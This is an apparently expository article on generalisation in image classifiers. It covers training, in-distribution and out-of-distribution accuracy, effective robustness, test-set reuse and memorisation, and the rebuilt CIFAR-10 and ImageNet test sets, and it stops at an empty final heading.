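# The generalisation gap in large image classifiers, and whether better in-distribution accuracy brings better out-of-distribution accuracy

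## Training accuracy, test accuracy and accuracy on shifted data

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list of classes, such as "frog" or "truck". Almost all the classifiers in current research are neural networks, which are functions with millions of adjustable parameters. To train one, engineers usually collect pictures with known labels, choose a loss function that assigns a penalty to each prediction, and let an algorithm adjust the parameters until the average penalty on those pictures is small. This method is called empirical risk minimisation (ERM). Given n training images xᵢ with labels yᵢ, the algorithm looks for the classifier f that minimises (1/n) Σ loss(f(xᵢ), yᵢ). The sum includes only the training images, so engineers have to test the classifier on other pictures to find out how well it does on them.

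The usual score is top-1 accuracy, the percentage of images for which the classifier's first choice is the correct label. Top-5 accuracy is the percentage for which the correct label is among the first five choices. "Accuracy" without a qualifier means top-1.

Much of the research uses two image collections, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, split evenly among ten classes (airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck), with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. ImageNet is far larger. According to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), the full collection has over 14 million images in more than 20,000 categories, but the benchmark researchers usually mean is a subset with 1,000 classes, used for an annual competition from 2010. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*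 (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) lists 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images in this subset from 2012 on. The organisers found candidate images through image search engines, then paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to vote on whether each one showed the object. Each image has a single label, and some classes differ only slightly, including 120 that are dog breeds.

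Because the organisers withheld the labels of the 100,000 test images, researchers mostly score their models on the validation images instead. *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (2014), for example, used the validation set as the test set in most experiments. If many groups, over many years, keep whichever variant of a model scores best on the same 50,000 validation images, some of the chosen models will score well partly because they happen to suit those particular images. This inflation of test scores through repeated model selection on the same test set is called adaptive overfitting.

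### Three accuracies, two differences

A classifier has at least three accuracies worth distinguishing. Training accuracy is its accuracy on the images it learned from. In-distribution (ID) accuracy is its accuracy on held-out images from the same source as the training images. Out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy is its accuracy on images that show the same classes but come from a different source, place or time, or differ in style or quality. A distribution shift is a difference between the sources of the training and test images.

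Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained the widely used network Inception v3 on ImageNet and measured 92.2% accuracy on the training images and 77.8% on the validation images. The generalisation gap is training accuracy minus in-distribution (ID) accuracy, here about 14 percentage points. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, tested a separately trained copy, which scored 78.0% on the same validation images and 66.1% on a new set of images they had gathered. The accuracy drop under shift is ID accuracy minus out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy, here about 12 points.

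Researchers use some terms inconsistently. Recht and colleagues use "generalization gap" for the random error that comes from testing on a finite sample, while other researchers use it for the difference between ID and OOD accuracy. Strictly, "in-sample" describes the training images, but people often use it for ID accuracy.

The loose usage matters because training accuracy does little to help compare modern networks. Zhang and colleagues trained three kinds of network on CIFAR-10 without the usual measures against overfitting, and all three reached 100% accuracy on the training images. On the test images, a small version of Inception scored 85.8%, a small AlexNet (an older design) 76.1%, and a plain multilayer network 52.4%. When they replaced the training labels with random ones, Inception again reached 100% in training but scored 9.8% on the test images, about what guessing among ten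 classes would give. A network can therefore have perfect training accuracy whether it has learned a great deal about the classes or nothing at all. If any accuracy on familiar data can predict how a classifier will do on other data, it must be ID accuracy.

### Where shifted test images come from

The mildest shifts come from rebuilt test sets, where any shift is unintended. Recht and colleagues collected 2,000 new images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet from each dataset's source, repeating the original collection and labelling steps as closely as they could.

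Other test sets differ from the training images on purpose. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, speak of a natural distribution shift where the test set consists of unmodified images (rebuilt test sets qualify too), and of a synthetic one where somebody has altered existing images in order to test robustness. Five natural test beds come up again and again:

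- *ObjectNet* shows objects against random backgrounds, in random rotations and from random viewpoints, and 113 of its classes overlap with ImageNet's.
- ImageNet-R, by Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, has 30,000 paintings, toys, embroideries and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes, although the instructions for ImageNet itself had asked for photographs only.
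- ImageNet-Sketch, which Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power*, put together from image searches, has about 50 black-and-white sketches for each of the 1,000 classes.
- ImageNet-A has 7,500 ordinary photographs from 200 classes. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, kept only pictures that a ResNet-50, a standard network, got wrong.
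- *WILDS* (2020) is a collection of ten datasets with shifts that arise in actual use, for instance between hospitals in tumour identification or between camera traps in wildlife monitoring.

ImageNet-A leaves out every picture that the ResNet-50 classified correctly. This filter was meant to remove pictures that a classifier can get right by using spurious features, which are cues that predict the class in the training source but not elsewhere. For example, cows tend to stand on green pasture, so a classifier can get most pictures of cows right by responding to the grass, but it will then fail on a cow in a car park. "Natural Adversarial Examples", the paper that introduced ImageNet-A, estimates that people still label about 90% of the remaining pictures correctly. Because of the filter, a ResNet-50 must do very badly on ImageNet-A, whatever its merits.

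Synthetic shifts are either corruptions or adversarial perturbations. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, which applies 15 types of corruption, including noise, blur, snow, fog and JPEG compression, to the ImageNet validation images at five levels of severity. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to the pixels that an attacker computes to make a particular classifier fail. Accuracy on corruptions is therefore an average over changes chosen without reference to the classifier, while adversarial accuracy is a worst case over all changes below some size.

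Every picture in these test sets belongs to one of the classes the classifier can choose from. This distinguishes OOD accuracy from OOD detection, the task of flagging pictures that belong to none of those classes.

Several of these datasets cover only some of ImageNet's classes, so a fair comparison needs ID accuracy on the same classes. ImageNet-R, for example, covers 200 classes, which are easier to tell apart than the full 1,000. On those 200 classes, a ResNet-50 has an error of 7.9% on ordinary images and 63.9% on the renditions, so its accuracy drops by 56 points. Using the 1,000-class error of 23.9% that Hendrycks and Dietterich report would understate the drop as 40 points.

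### Reading a plot of ID against OOD accuracy

Testing one model on one shift shows only how much its accuracy drops. To see whether models that do better on ID images also do better on OOD images, researchers need many models, and they nearly always show the result in the same kind of plot. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) describe the method in *Accuracy on the Line*. They train many models on images from one source, varying the architecture, the amount of training data, the random seed and other factors. They test each model on held-out images from that source and on images from another, then plot one point per model, with ID accuracy on the horizontal axis and OOD accuracy on the vertical.

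A model that lost no accuracy under the shift would sit on the diagonal, where the two accuracies are equal. Most points lie below it, and on ordinary percentage axes a point's vertical distance from the diagonal is that model's accuracy drop. If the points form a thin rising band, ID accuracy nearly determines OOD accuracy, and ranking models by one gives much the same order as ranking them by the other. On many shifts the points do lie close to one straight line, a finding called "accuracy on the line". But in a dataset of tissue samples where the OOD images come from a new hospital, Miller and colleagues found models with 95% ID accuracy whose OOD accuracy was anywhere from about 50%, which is chance on that task, to 95%. Those points are spread out vertically, so ID accuracy is almost no help in choosing a model for the new hospital.

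Recht and colleagues calculate that with 10,000 test images, the 95% confidence interval for a model's accuracy extends up to one percentage point either way, so two models half a point apart may well be equally good.

The axes of these plots usually do not run in plain percentages. Accuracy cannot go below 0% or above 100%, and near the top a single point is much harder to gain than in the middle. Miller and colleagues therefore use the probit scale, which replaces an accuracy p by Φ⁻¹(p), the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution. In other words, p becomes the number z for which a standard normal variable falls below z with probability p. Some values:

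| Accuracy | 50% | 80% | 89% | 95% | 98% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position on the probit scale | 0 | 0.84 | 1.23 | 1.64 | 2.05 |

On this scale, the distance from 95% to 98% is 0.41 and the distance from 80% to 89% is 0.39, so three percentage points near the top take up about as much room as nine lower down. The scale stretches the region near 0% in the same way. Taori and colleagues use the logit, log(p/(1 − p)), for the same purpose.

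A straight line on probit axes is generally a curve on ordinary axes, so models that fall by the same amount on the probit scale can lose different numbers of percentage points. If a shift lowered every model by 0.4 on the probit scale, a model with 80% ID accuracy would fall to 67%, a drop of 13 points, and a model with 95% would fall to 89%, a drop of 6.

### Effective robustness

Once there is a line, a model's distance from it becomes a quantity of interest. Taori and colleagues motivate the idea with two imaginary models. One has 80% ID and 75% OOD accuracy, the other 90% and 76%. The second is slightly better on the shifted images, but it started ten points higher and lost 14 points where the first lost 5. To call it the more robust of the two would be to confuse robustness with being good at the original task. They propose to compare each model with what its ID accuracy would lead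 one to expect. If β(x) is the OOD accuracy that the line predicts for a model with ID accuracy x, then

effective robustness = OOD accuracy − β(ID accuracy).

Suppose the line is OOD = 1.11 × ID − 20.2, in percentage points, which is the fit that Recht and colleagues obtained for ImageNet models on their rebuilt test set. For a model at 80% the line predicts 1.11 × 80 − 20.2 = 68.6%. If the model in fact scores 72%, it has 3.4 points of effective robustness. The Inception v3 from above, at 78.0%, should score 66.4% and scored 66.1%, so its effective robustness is about −0.3, which is to say that it behaves like an ordinary model. (This line is straight on plain percentage axes. It works over the range of the models behind it, but it would predict a negative accuracy for any model below about 18%.)

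A model with positive effective robustness can still be less accurate on shifted data than an ordinary model. By the same line, an ordinary model with 85% test accuracy should reach 74.2% on the shifted images, compared with 72% for the effectively robust model. Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021) also make this point in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, and add that models more than one percentage point above the line are exceedingly rare. A model's effective robustness also depends on which models are used to fit the line. Taori and colleagues used 78 models trained on the standard ImageNet training set with no special measures for robustness, and a different baseline would give every model a different score.

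The measure is good at identifying improvements that come only from better ID accuracy. In *CNS-Bench* (2025), larger members of one family of classifiers lost less accuracy under shift than smaller ones. After a correction for ID accuracy, the correlation between size and OOD accuracy was negative (−0.36), so the extra parameters had helped only by improving ID accuracy.

### Three views of the evidence

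One view is that raising in-distribution accuracy reliably raises out-of-distribution accuracy. Miller and colleagues support this view with plots of one against the other, in which many different models fall on the same line.

Another view is that training data matters most. Taori and colleagues found that almost all the high-accuracy models that did better on shifted data than their test accuracy predicted had been trained on larger and more varied collections of images. The best-known later case is CLIP, which was trained on images together with text. It can do zero-shot classification, matching a picture to text descriptions of the classes without training on the task's own images. Andreassen and colleagues call it the most notable model to exceed the predicted accuracy on shifted data.

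The third view is that the correlation hides failures, because a model can gain ID accuracy by relying on spurious features. A linear trend across some test sets therefore does not guarantee good accuracy at a hospital, or on a group of images, where those features lead to wrong predictions.

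## How large the gap is between training images and new images from the same source

Zhang and colleagues repeated their random-label experiment on ImageNet. With Inception v3 and the training algorithm's settings unchanged, the network reached 95.2% accuracy on the randomly labelled training images and 0.11% on the validation images, a gap of 95 points. Guessing would give 0.1%. With the correct labels, and still without measures against overfitting, the same network reached 99.5% on the training images and 59.8% on the validation images, a gap of 40 points.

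Both runs used the same network and the same images, so the network's capacity (the range of labellings it can fit) cannot account for the difference. This is awkward for statistical learning theory, which traditionally bounds test error by training error plus a term that grows with capacity. One standard measure of capacity is the empirical Rademacher complexity. For a class H of classifiers that output +1 or −1, it is

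E[ max over h in H of (1/n) Σ σᵢ h(xᵢ) ],

where each σᵢ is a random label, +1 or −1, and E is the average over many random labellings. It therefore measures how well the best classifier in the class fits random labels. For a class that can fit all of them it equals 1, the maximum, and the bound then permits any test error at all. Zhang and colleagues expect a value close to 1 for the networks they tested. They also prove that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can fit any labelling of n images with d pixel values each. For CIFAR-10 that comes to about 103,000 weights, and their small Inception network has 1.65 million.

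The random-label result is evidence against the idea that training can reach only a small class of simple functions among those a network could represent. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains that if this were so, training error on the random labels would have been high. Even with two of the usual remedies for overfitting, dropout (switching off random parts of the network during training) and weight decay (a penalty on large parameters), Inception v3 fitted 91.2% of the random labels.

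The gap widened when Zhang and colleagues weakened the relation between images and labels by randomising a growing share of the CIFAR-10 labels. Training accuracy stayed at 100%, while test error rose steadily towards the 90% expected from guessing. A small gap on real labels therefore depends on the data and the training as much as on the network.

### Training and validation accuracy on ImageNet

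The table compares network designs, using the 2016 runs of Zhang and colleagues and experiments from two later papers. Zhong, Milsom and Murray (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Muon*, trained a ResNet-50, a design from 2015, and a small vision transformer, a type of network from 2020. They used ordinary training and several variants of sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which looks for parameters that keep the loss low even after a small worst-case change to them. Nakkiran, Neyshabur and Sedghi (2020), in *The Deep Bootstrap Framework*, trained a plain multilayer network on ImageNet as a side experiment.

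| Network and training | Year of experiment | Training accuracy | Validation accuracy | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, no measures against overfitting | 2016 | 99.5% | 59.8% | 40 |
| Inception v3, augmentation only | 2016 | 92.3% | 73.0% | 19 |
| Inception v3, augmentation, dropout and weight decay | 2016 | 92.2% | 77.8% | 14 |
| Plain multilayer network | 2020 | 30% | 21% | 9 |
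| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 2026 | 93.3% | 77.4% | 16 |
| ResNet-50, best SAM variant | 2026 | 93.7% | 78.6% | 15 |
| Vision transformer, ordinary training | 2026 | 92.4% | 74.3% | 18 |
| Vision transformer, best SAM variant | 2026 | 89.8% | 80.2% | 10 |

The gaps range from 10 to 19 points, excluding the plain multilayer network and the unregularised Inception v3. These gaps are much smaller than the 95 points of the random-label run, but they still mean a large increase in errors. The best Inception v3 misclassifies 22% of the validation images, nearly three times its 8% error rate on the training images.

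The size of the gap does not reliably show how good a network is. The plain multilayer network has the smallest gap in the table and is by far the worst classifier. For the vision transformer, the best SAM variant lowered training accuracy by almost 3 points and raised validation accuracy by 6. Zhong and colleagues also tested their transformers on the paintings and other renditions in ImageNet-R. The six training methods ranked in the same order on these as on the validation images, and the two with the highest training accuracy ranked last on both.

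Augmentation means training on randomly altered copies of the images, such as cropped, mirrored or recoloured ones. It makes training accuracy hard to compare between papers, because researchers can measure it on either the altered copies or the originals. A training program can record accuracy on the altered copies as it runs, but accuracy on the originals requires a separate test. Accuracy on the altered copies is lower, since a tight crop may cut off half the object, and with heavy augmentation it can fall below validation accuracy, which would make the gap negative. Some recipes also blend two images and their labels, so there is no longer a single correct answer. Validation accuracy avoids this ambiguity because researchers measure it on unaltered images.

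### Training that uses each image only once

Training usually goes through the same images dozens or hundreds of times, which gives the network many chances to memorise them. If the collection is so large that training ends after about one pass, the parameters cannot yet depend on an image when it first comes up, so accuracy on incoming images is an estimate of held-out accuracy. By the end of training, each image has contributed to only one small adjustment among a great many, so training accuracy and in-distribution accuracy should be nearly equal.

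Nakkiran and colleagues therefore state that all models will have a small gap when trained on more than a billion images. They mention networks trained on 300 million images from Google's JFT collection, and on a billion from Instagram, which could not fully fit even their training data. They don't report both training and held-out accuracy for these networks, so the claim rests more on the reasoning above than on measurement.

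What they did measure is how much a network loses by repeating images. The usual way to split up test error is

test error = training error + generalisation gap.

When training error is zero, this only restates that the gap equals the test error. Nakkiran and colleagues propose a different split:

test error = test error of an ideal learner + remainder.

The ideal learner is the same network, trained with the same algorithm for the same number of steps, but on fresh images at every step. The real network's test error is the ideal learner's test error plus a remainder, which is the extra error from reusing images. This is true by definition, so the empirical claim is that the remainder is small.

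Testing this required far more images than CIFAR-10 has, so the researchers generated 6 million with an image generator trained on CIFAR-10 and labelled them with a classifier that had 98.5% accuracy. The real network trained on 50,000 of these images 100 times, and the ideal learner trained on 5 million once. The researchers compared the two by soft error, which is one minus the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. For 500 random convolutional networks with 70,000 to 5.5 million parameters, the two soft errors were often within 3 percentage points of each other, even though the ideal learner had 100 times as many different images.

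A large generalisation gap therefore need not mean that test accuracy has suffered. Repeating images raised training accuracy but left test accuracy roughly where fresh images would have put it. The comparison stops once the real network's training error falls below 1%, after which the real network hardly changes while the ideal learner keeps improving. According to Nakkiran and colleagues, a larger training set helps mainly by delaying this point, and augmentation works in much the same way.

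One experiment compared a convolutional network of 6.6 million parameters with a fully connected network of 1.2 billion, which can represent every function the convolutional one can. Both fitted 50,000 training images almost perfectly, but the convolutional network had lower test error. It also learned faster when trained only on fresh images. Each network's test error was nearly the same whether it reused the 50,000 images or saw fresh ones throughout. Explaining why some networks generalise better therefore means explaining why they learn faster from fresh images, which the experiment does not do.

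One reason for caution is that the images were artificial. A second experiment used real photographs of dogs and birds, but it only approximated the ideal learner, going through 155,000 images up to eight times. The remainder was also larger with small training sets and without augmentation, and it can be large even in linear regression.

### Reuse of the test set

Adaptive overfitting may have inflated the validation accuracies above. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) points out that the official ImageNet example for PyTorch, a widely used software library, measures accuracy on the validation images after every pass through the training data and keeps the version of the network that scores highest.

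Reusing a test set could in theory inflate measured accuracy severely. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) gives the orders of magnitude. If researchers fix k models in advance and test them on n images, the largest error among the measured accuracies is on the order of √(log k / n). If they choose models based on earlier scores, a simple strategy can inflate the result by as much as √(k / n). For 500 models and 50,000 images, ignoring constants, these are about 1 and 10 percentage points respectively.

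Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions, randomly divides each test set into a public part, whose scores participants can see during the competition, and a private part, whose scores stay hidden until the end. Participants can overfit only to the public part, so comparing the two scores tests for overfitting. *The Ladder* (2015), by Blum and Hardt, cites many complaints on Kaggle's forums that public scores were inflated.

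*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) examined 120 classification competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. In the 34 that used plain accuracy, the average difference between public and private accuracy was mostly within 2 points, and was negative about as often as positive. Of the five competitions with larger differences, one had a split that was not random, three had a public or private test set of about 200 examples or fewer, and one had data from only seven people.

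Overfitting should be worst among the highest-scoring submissions, so Roelofs and colleagues also looked at the top 10%. In one competition with 24,532 submissions, the public scores of this group were about 1 point too high. Differences larger than chance would produce were common, but in big test sets even a tiny difference meets that standard. They suggest 10,000 test examples as a reasonable minimum. The CIFAR-10 test set has exactly that many, and the ImageNet validation set has five times as many. More recently, *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) also found that public and private scores generally move together, though with considerable variance.

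These competitions are an imperfect proxy for ImageNet. Many did not involve images, and Kaggle limits how often participants can resubmit, whereas anyone can test a network on the ImageNet validation images without limit.

Mania and colleagues explain why the damage may be limited there too. For each pair of 66 ImageNet models, they measured the share of images that both models got right or both got wrong. The average was 85%, compared with the 62% expected if the models made their mistakes independently. A test score is too high when the test set happens to contain unusually many images that the model gets right. If two models get the same images right, their scores are too high by the same amount, and testing both gives hardly more chance of a lucky result than testing one.

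Mania and colleagues also calculated how much the similarity between models helps. They first considered models that are fixed in advance and have a typical accuracy of 75.6%. The standard calculation guarantees that researchers can test about 257,000 such models on 50,000 images and, with 95% probability, have every score within one percentage point of the true accuracy. Accounting for similarity raises the number of models about fourfold. Similarity also improves the theoretical guarantee when researchers choose models based on earlier scores, provided that the models they might try are similar enough.

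Fregonara and colleagues measured how much picking a model by its test score inflates its reported accuracy. In each run on CIFAR-10, they trained 30 versions of a network with different settings, then picked one version by its validation score and one by its test score. Across eight architectures and 7,200 trained networks, picking by test score raised the reported accuracy by only 0.08 to 0.18 points, about half of the ordinary variation between runs. Both methods picked the same version in nearly half of the runs, and the ranking of the eight architectures did not change. These results cover a single random search, not a decade of test-set reuse by many groups. The rebuilt test sets of Recht and colleagues provide a second check that covers this longer reuse.

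### Memorised images that raise test accuracy

Since reuse of the test set adds so little, most of a gap of 10 to 20 points must come from the training images themselves. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, asked which of those images a network memorises, and whether it would do better without them. They define the memorisation of a training image i as

P(correct on i after training with i) − P(correct on i after training without i),

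where the probability is over the randomness of training. A typical picture of a bobsled scores near 0, because other bobsled pictures suffice to classify it. A mislabelled or very odd picture scores near 1. Averaged over all training images, the formula gives training accuracy minus accuracy on images left out of training, which is essentially the generalisation gap. The gap is thus the average amount of memorisation.

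Retraining a network once for every omitted image would take far too much computation, so Feldman and Zhang trained 2,000 networks on ImageNet, each on a random 70% of the images. They then compared the networks trained on a given image with those trained without it. About 32% of the training images had a memorisation of at least 0.3. Removing all of these lowered test accuracy by 3.4 points, while removing the same number of images at random lowered it by 2.6. The memorised images therefore contributed more to test accuracy than the average image, even though they included the outliers and the labelling errors.

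The explanation, which Feldman proposed in 2019, is that image collections have a long tail of rare kinds of picture. A training set may contain just one example of a rare kind, and a network that memorises it will also get similar test images right. Feldman and Zhang found 1,641 such pairs of training and test images on ImageNet. The pairs involved 1,462 test images, or 2.9% of the test set, and 1,298 of these depended on a single training image.

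On CIFAR-100, a relative of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, they removed the training images in such pairs and trained again. Test accuracy fell from 76.1% to 73.5%. On the 888 test images in the pairs, it fell from 72% to 45%, which accounts for nearly the whole loss. Part of the benefit of keeping the paired training images is an artefact, because the strongest pairs were mostly near-duplicates or photographs from the same series, and new data will not contain such close matches to the training images. But in more than 80% of the pairs the influence was weaker, and most of these pairs showed similar objects in unrelated pictures.

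A training algorithm cannot distinguish a single example of a rare kind of image from a labelling error, because in both cases the label differs from the one the other images would lead you to expect. To learn from the rare examples, it must also memorise the errors, which widens the gap without improving test accuracy. Closing the gap by preventing memorisation would therefore lower test accuracy, and Feldman and Zhang expect it to fall most for groups with few training images.

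## What happened when the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets were rebuilt

Recht and colleagues rebuilt the two test sets to find out whether a decade of reuse had inflated the scores of published models. For CIFAR-10 they went back to its source, Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million small web pictures filed under the search keywords that found them. The mix of keywords affects what the pictures in a class look like. The most common keyword in the airplane class is "stealth bomber", and stealth bombers look little like airliners. Recht and colleagues therefore traced every CIFAR-10 image to its keyword and drew new pictures from the 25 most common keywords of each class, in the original proportions. One of them picked about 9,000 candidates, following the instructions given to the paid students who had labelled CIFAR-10, and another reviewed the picks. They then sampled 2,000 of the remaining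 images, replacing any that nearly duplicated an existing CIFAR-10 image.

For ImageNet, Recht and colleagues modelled their new test set on the original validation set, which came almost entirely from Flickr. They searched Flickr for pictures from a similar period and showed them to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk in grids of 48. As in the original project, the workers ticked the pictures that showed a given class. At least ten workers judged each picture. The grids also contained some of the original validation images, so that the researchers could measure how often the same workers accepted those. The final set has ten images for each class, selected without using any classifier.

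### Lower accuracy, nearly the same ranking

On the rebuilt test sets, the 34 CIFAR-10 models lost between 3 and 15 percentage points of accuracy, and the ImageNet models lost roughly 11 to 14. The table shows three well-known ImageNet networks, with the drop on the probit scale in the last column.

| Network | Old validation images | New images | Drop in points | Drop on the probit scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
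| AlexNet (2012) | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 | 0.31 |
| ResNet-152 (2015) | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 | 0.34 |
| PNASNet (2018) | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 | 0.36 |

PNASNet had the highest accuracy on the old images. Its top-5 accuracy fell from 96% to 90% on the new ones, close to the 89% of the best entry in the 2013 ImageNet competition. Recht and colleagues therefore equate the drop with roughly five years of progress.

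The ranking hardly changed. On CIFAR-10 no model moved by more than four places. On ImageNet, AlexNet and ResNet-152 kept their positions exactly, and PNASNet slipped from first to third. The accuracies lie close to a straight line on both datasets, and Recht and colleagues show that a simple model of image difficulty would produce such a line. In percentage points, the fit for CIFAR-10 is

new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7

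with a 95% confidence interval for the slope of 1.63 to 1.76. The ImageNet line is the one from the example of effective robustness. Its slope is 1.11, with an interval of 1.07 to 1.19.

### Overfitting or different images

Recht and colleagues split the drop in accuracy into three parts. The "generalization gap" is sampling error, and the "adaptivity gap" is adaptive overfitting. The "distribution gap" is the difference in accuracy between the old and new sources of images if one could test on unlimited images from each.

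Sampling error is far too small. With 10,000 images it stays within 2 points even at a confidence level of 99.99%.

Separating the other two requires comparing many models. Later models were selected over more rounds on the same test images, so if overfitting had kept growing, part of each gain on the old images would not carry over to the new ones, and the line relating new accuracy to old accuracy would have a slope below 1. Instead, each percentage point gained on the old images came with a gain of 1.69 points on the new CIFAR-10 images and 1.11 points on the new ImageNet images.

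However, how far the slope exceeds 1 depends partly on the scale. A harder test set leaves more room for improvement, so a better model should gain more points on it. On the probit scale, which adjusts for this, the newest network in the table loses slightly more than the oldest. The stronger evidence against growing overfitting is that years of gains carried over almost in full to images that nobody had used for tuning.

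The slope also cannot reveal overfitting that inflates every model's score by the same amount, because this would lower the whole line without tilting it. Recht and colleagues concede this and say that a proper test would need images from the original collection. One of their CIFAR-10 experiments comes close to such a test. They divided the training images into five parts, trained networks on four of them plus the usual test images, and tested the networks on the fifth, repeating this until each part had been left out once. If reuse had inflated scores on the usual test images, accuracy on the left-out images should have been lower. A VGG network (a standard design from 2014) scored 93.6% on the usual test set, 93.5% to 94.0% on the five parts, and 84.9% on the rebuilt set. Two networks with higher accuracy showed the same pattern. Overfitting to the test set can therefore explain hardly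 any of the drop on CIFAR-10.

Other explanations for CIFAR-10 did no better:

- About 8% of the old test images nearly duplicate a training image, which makes them easy. For a network with 93% accuracy, this accounts for 0.6 points.
- Retuning a VGG network's settings raised its accuracy on the new images from 85.3% to 85.8%.
- Adding half of the new images to the training set raised accuracy on the other half from 84.9% to 85.4% at best.
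- Networks trained to tell old test images from new ones were right 53.1% of the time at best, where guessing gives 50%.

The difference between the new CIFAR-10 images and the original ones must therefore be subtle, although 3,200 training images may have been too few for a network to learn it.

### How often workers accept an image

Difficulty is easier to estimate on ImageNet, because of the workers' votes. An image's selection frequency is the share of workers who tick it when they see it with its class name. Recht and colleagues built three versions of the new set from the same pool of Flickr pictures. The results above come from MatchedFrequency, the version designed to match the old validation set's spread of selection frequencies within each class. If 40% of the old goldfish images had a selection frequency between 0.6 and 0.8, for example, then four of the ten new goldfish images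 should too.

| Version | Rule for choosing images | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MatchedFrequency | Same frequencies as the old images | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Threshold0.7 | Frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| TopImages | The ten highest in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

Recht and colleagues checked all three versions by hand and removed wrong labels, yet average accuracy differs by up to 14 points between them. That gap is about as large as the range of accuracies among the post-AlexNet convolutional networks they tested. An ImageNet score therefore depends heavily on how strictly the dataset's makers selected from correctly labelled pictures.

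In the same experiment, the old validation images had an average selection frequency of 0.71, slightly below the 0.73 of MatchedFrequency. If selection frequency measures difficulty, the new images should have been no harder than the old ones, yet accuracy fell by almost 12 points.

### Why matching the votes did not match the difficulty

*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) attributes most of the discrepancy to the small number of votes per image. An image's true selection frequency is the share of all possible workers who would tick it, and ten workers give only a rough estimate of that share. The errors average out to zero for any given image, but they still bias the matching.

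Suppose, for example, that there are only two kinds of picture: clear ones, which 90% of workers would tick, and unclear ones, which 60% would tick. The chance that exactly eight of ten workers tick a picture is 19.4% if it is clear and 12.1% if it is unclear. Assume that 900 out of 1,000 old validation images are clear, because they have already passed a selection, and that 500 out of 1,000 new candidates are clear, because they come straight from Flickr.

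| | Clear, with 8 votes | Unclear, with 8 votes | Share that are clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 old images | 174 | 12 | 94% |
| 1,000 new candidates | 97 | 60 | 62% |

If you replace each old image with eight votes with a candidate that also has eight, the votes match perfectly, but the share of clear pictures falls from 94% to 62%. This happens because high-count candidates are more often unclear pictures that got their votes by chance than old images with the same count are.

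Engstrom and colleagues also work out the effect on a whole dataset in a simplified model. They let the true frequencies follow a Beta(α, β) distribution in the Flickr pool and a Beta(α + 1, β) distribution in the old set (Beta distributions are a flexible family for values between 0 and 1). Matching on n votes per image then produces a mixture of the two:

n/(n + α + β) × old set + (α + β)/(n + α + β) × Flickr pool.

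With α = β = 2, the average true frequency is 0.6 in the old set and 0.5 in the pool. Ten votes per image give a mixture of 10/14 old set and 4/14 pool, with an average of 0.57. Forty votes would raise the average to 0.59, but no finite number of votes would raise it to 0.6.

The votes used for the matching cannot reveal the problem. Engstrom and colleagues compare the situation to flipping a large pile of fair coins ten times each. A few will land heads every time, and only more flips can distinguish them from coins with two heads.

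Engstrom and colleagues therefore collected more votes from 40 workers per image, mixing old and new images in the same grids. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the old images and 80.7% for the new ones. The new images' average was now 4.5 points lower than the old images', whereas in the 2019 votes it had been 2 points higher. Both averages were higher than in 2019, perhaps because the team admitted only workers with a good record, but the workers could not tell which images were old.

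The 2019 votes show signs of the same bias. Accuracy on the unfiltered Flickr pool was 20.8 points lower than on the old validation images. When Engstrom and colleagues reweighted the pool to match the old images using five votes per image, the difference shrank to 14.0 points. With ten votes it was 12.2 points and still falling, though it should have levelled off by then if ten votes were enough to measure difficulty.

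To correct for the bias, one needs the accuracy that a model would have on the new images if their true selection frequencies were distributed like those of the old images. This is

∫ a(s) p(s) ds,

where a(s) is the model's accuracy on new images with true frequency s, and p(s) is the density of s among the old images. Nobody can observe s itself, so Engstrom and colleagues estimated the result in three ways:

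- Treating the 40 votes as exact reduced the average drop from 11.7 to 5.7 points. Some bias remains in this figure, since 40 votes are noisy too.
- The jackknife, a standard method that estimates bias by leaving out one worker at a time, reduced the drop to 4.6 points.
- A statistical model that treats each vote count as a random draw around an unknown true frequency reduced it to 3.6 points, give or take 1.5.

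By the last estimate, the lower selection frequencies account for 8.1 points of the 11.7-point drop. That figure depends on the assumed shape of the curves a(s) and p(s), but the lower frequencies account for half of the drop even under the crudest of the three methods.

The correction also changes the slope of the line, from 1.13 ± 0.05 to 1.01 ± 0.09. This weakens the case against overfitting, because equal overfitting in all models would produce a slope of 1 with every model 3.6 points lower. Other causes would also produce this pattern. Some workers tick more pictures than others, which adds noise that the correction ignores. Also, two groups of workers approved the old images, ImageNet's original workers and the recent ones, while only the recent workers approved the new images. If the two groups had somewhat different standards, the old images would be easier in a way that could not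 be detected from the recent votes.

### The lost MNIST digits

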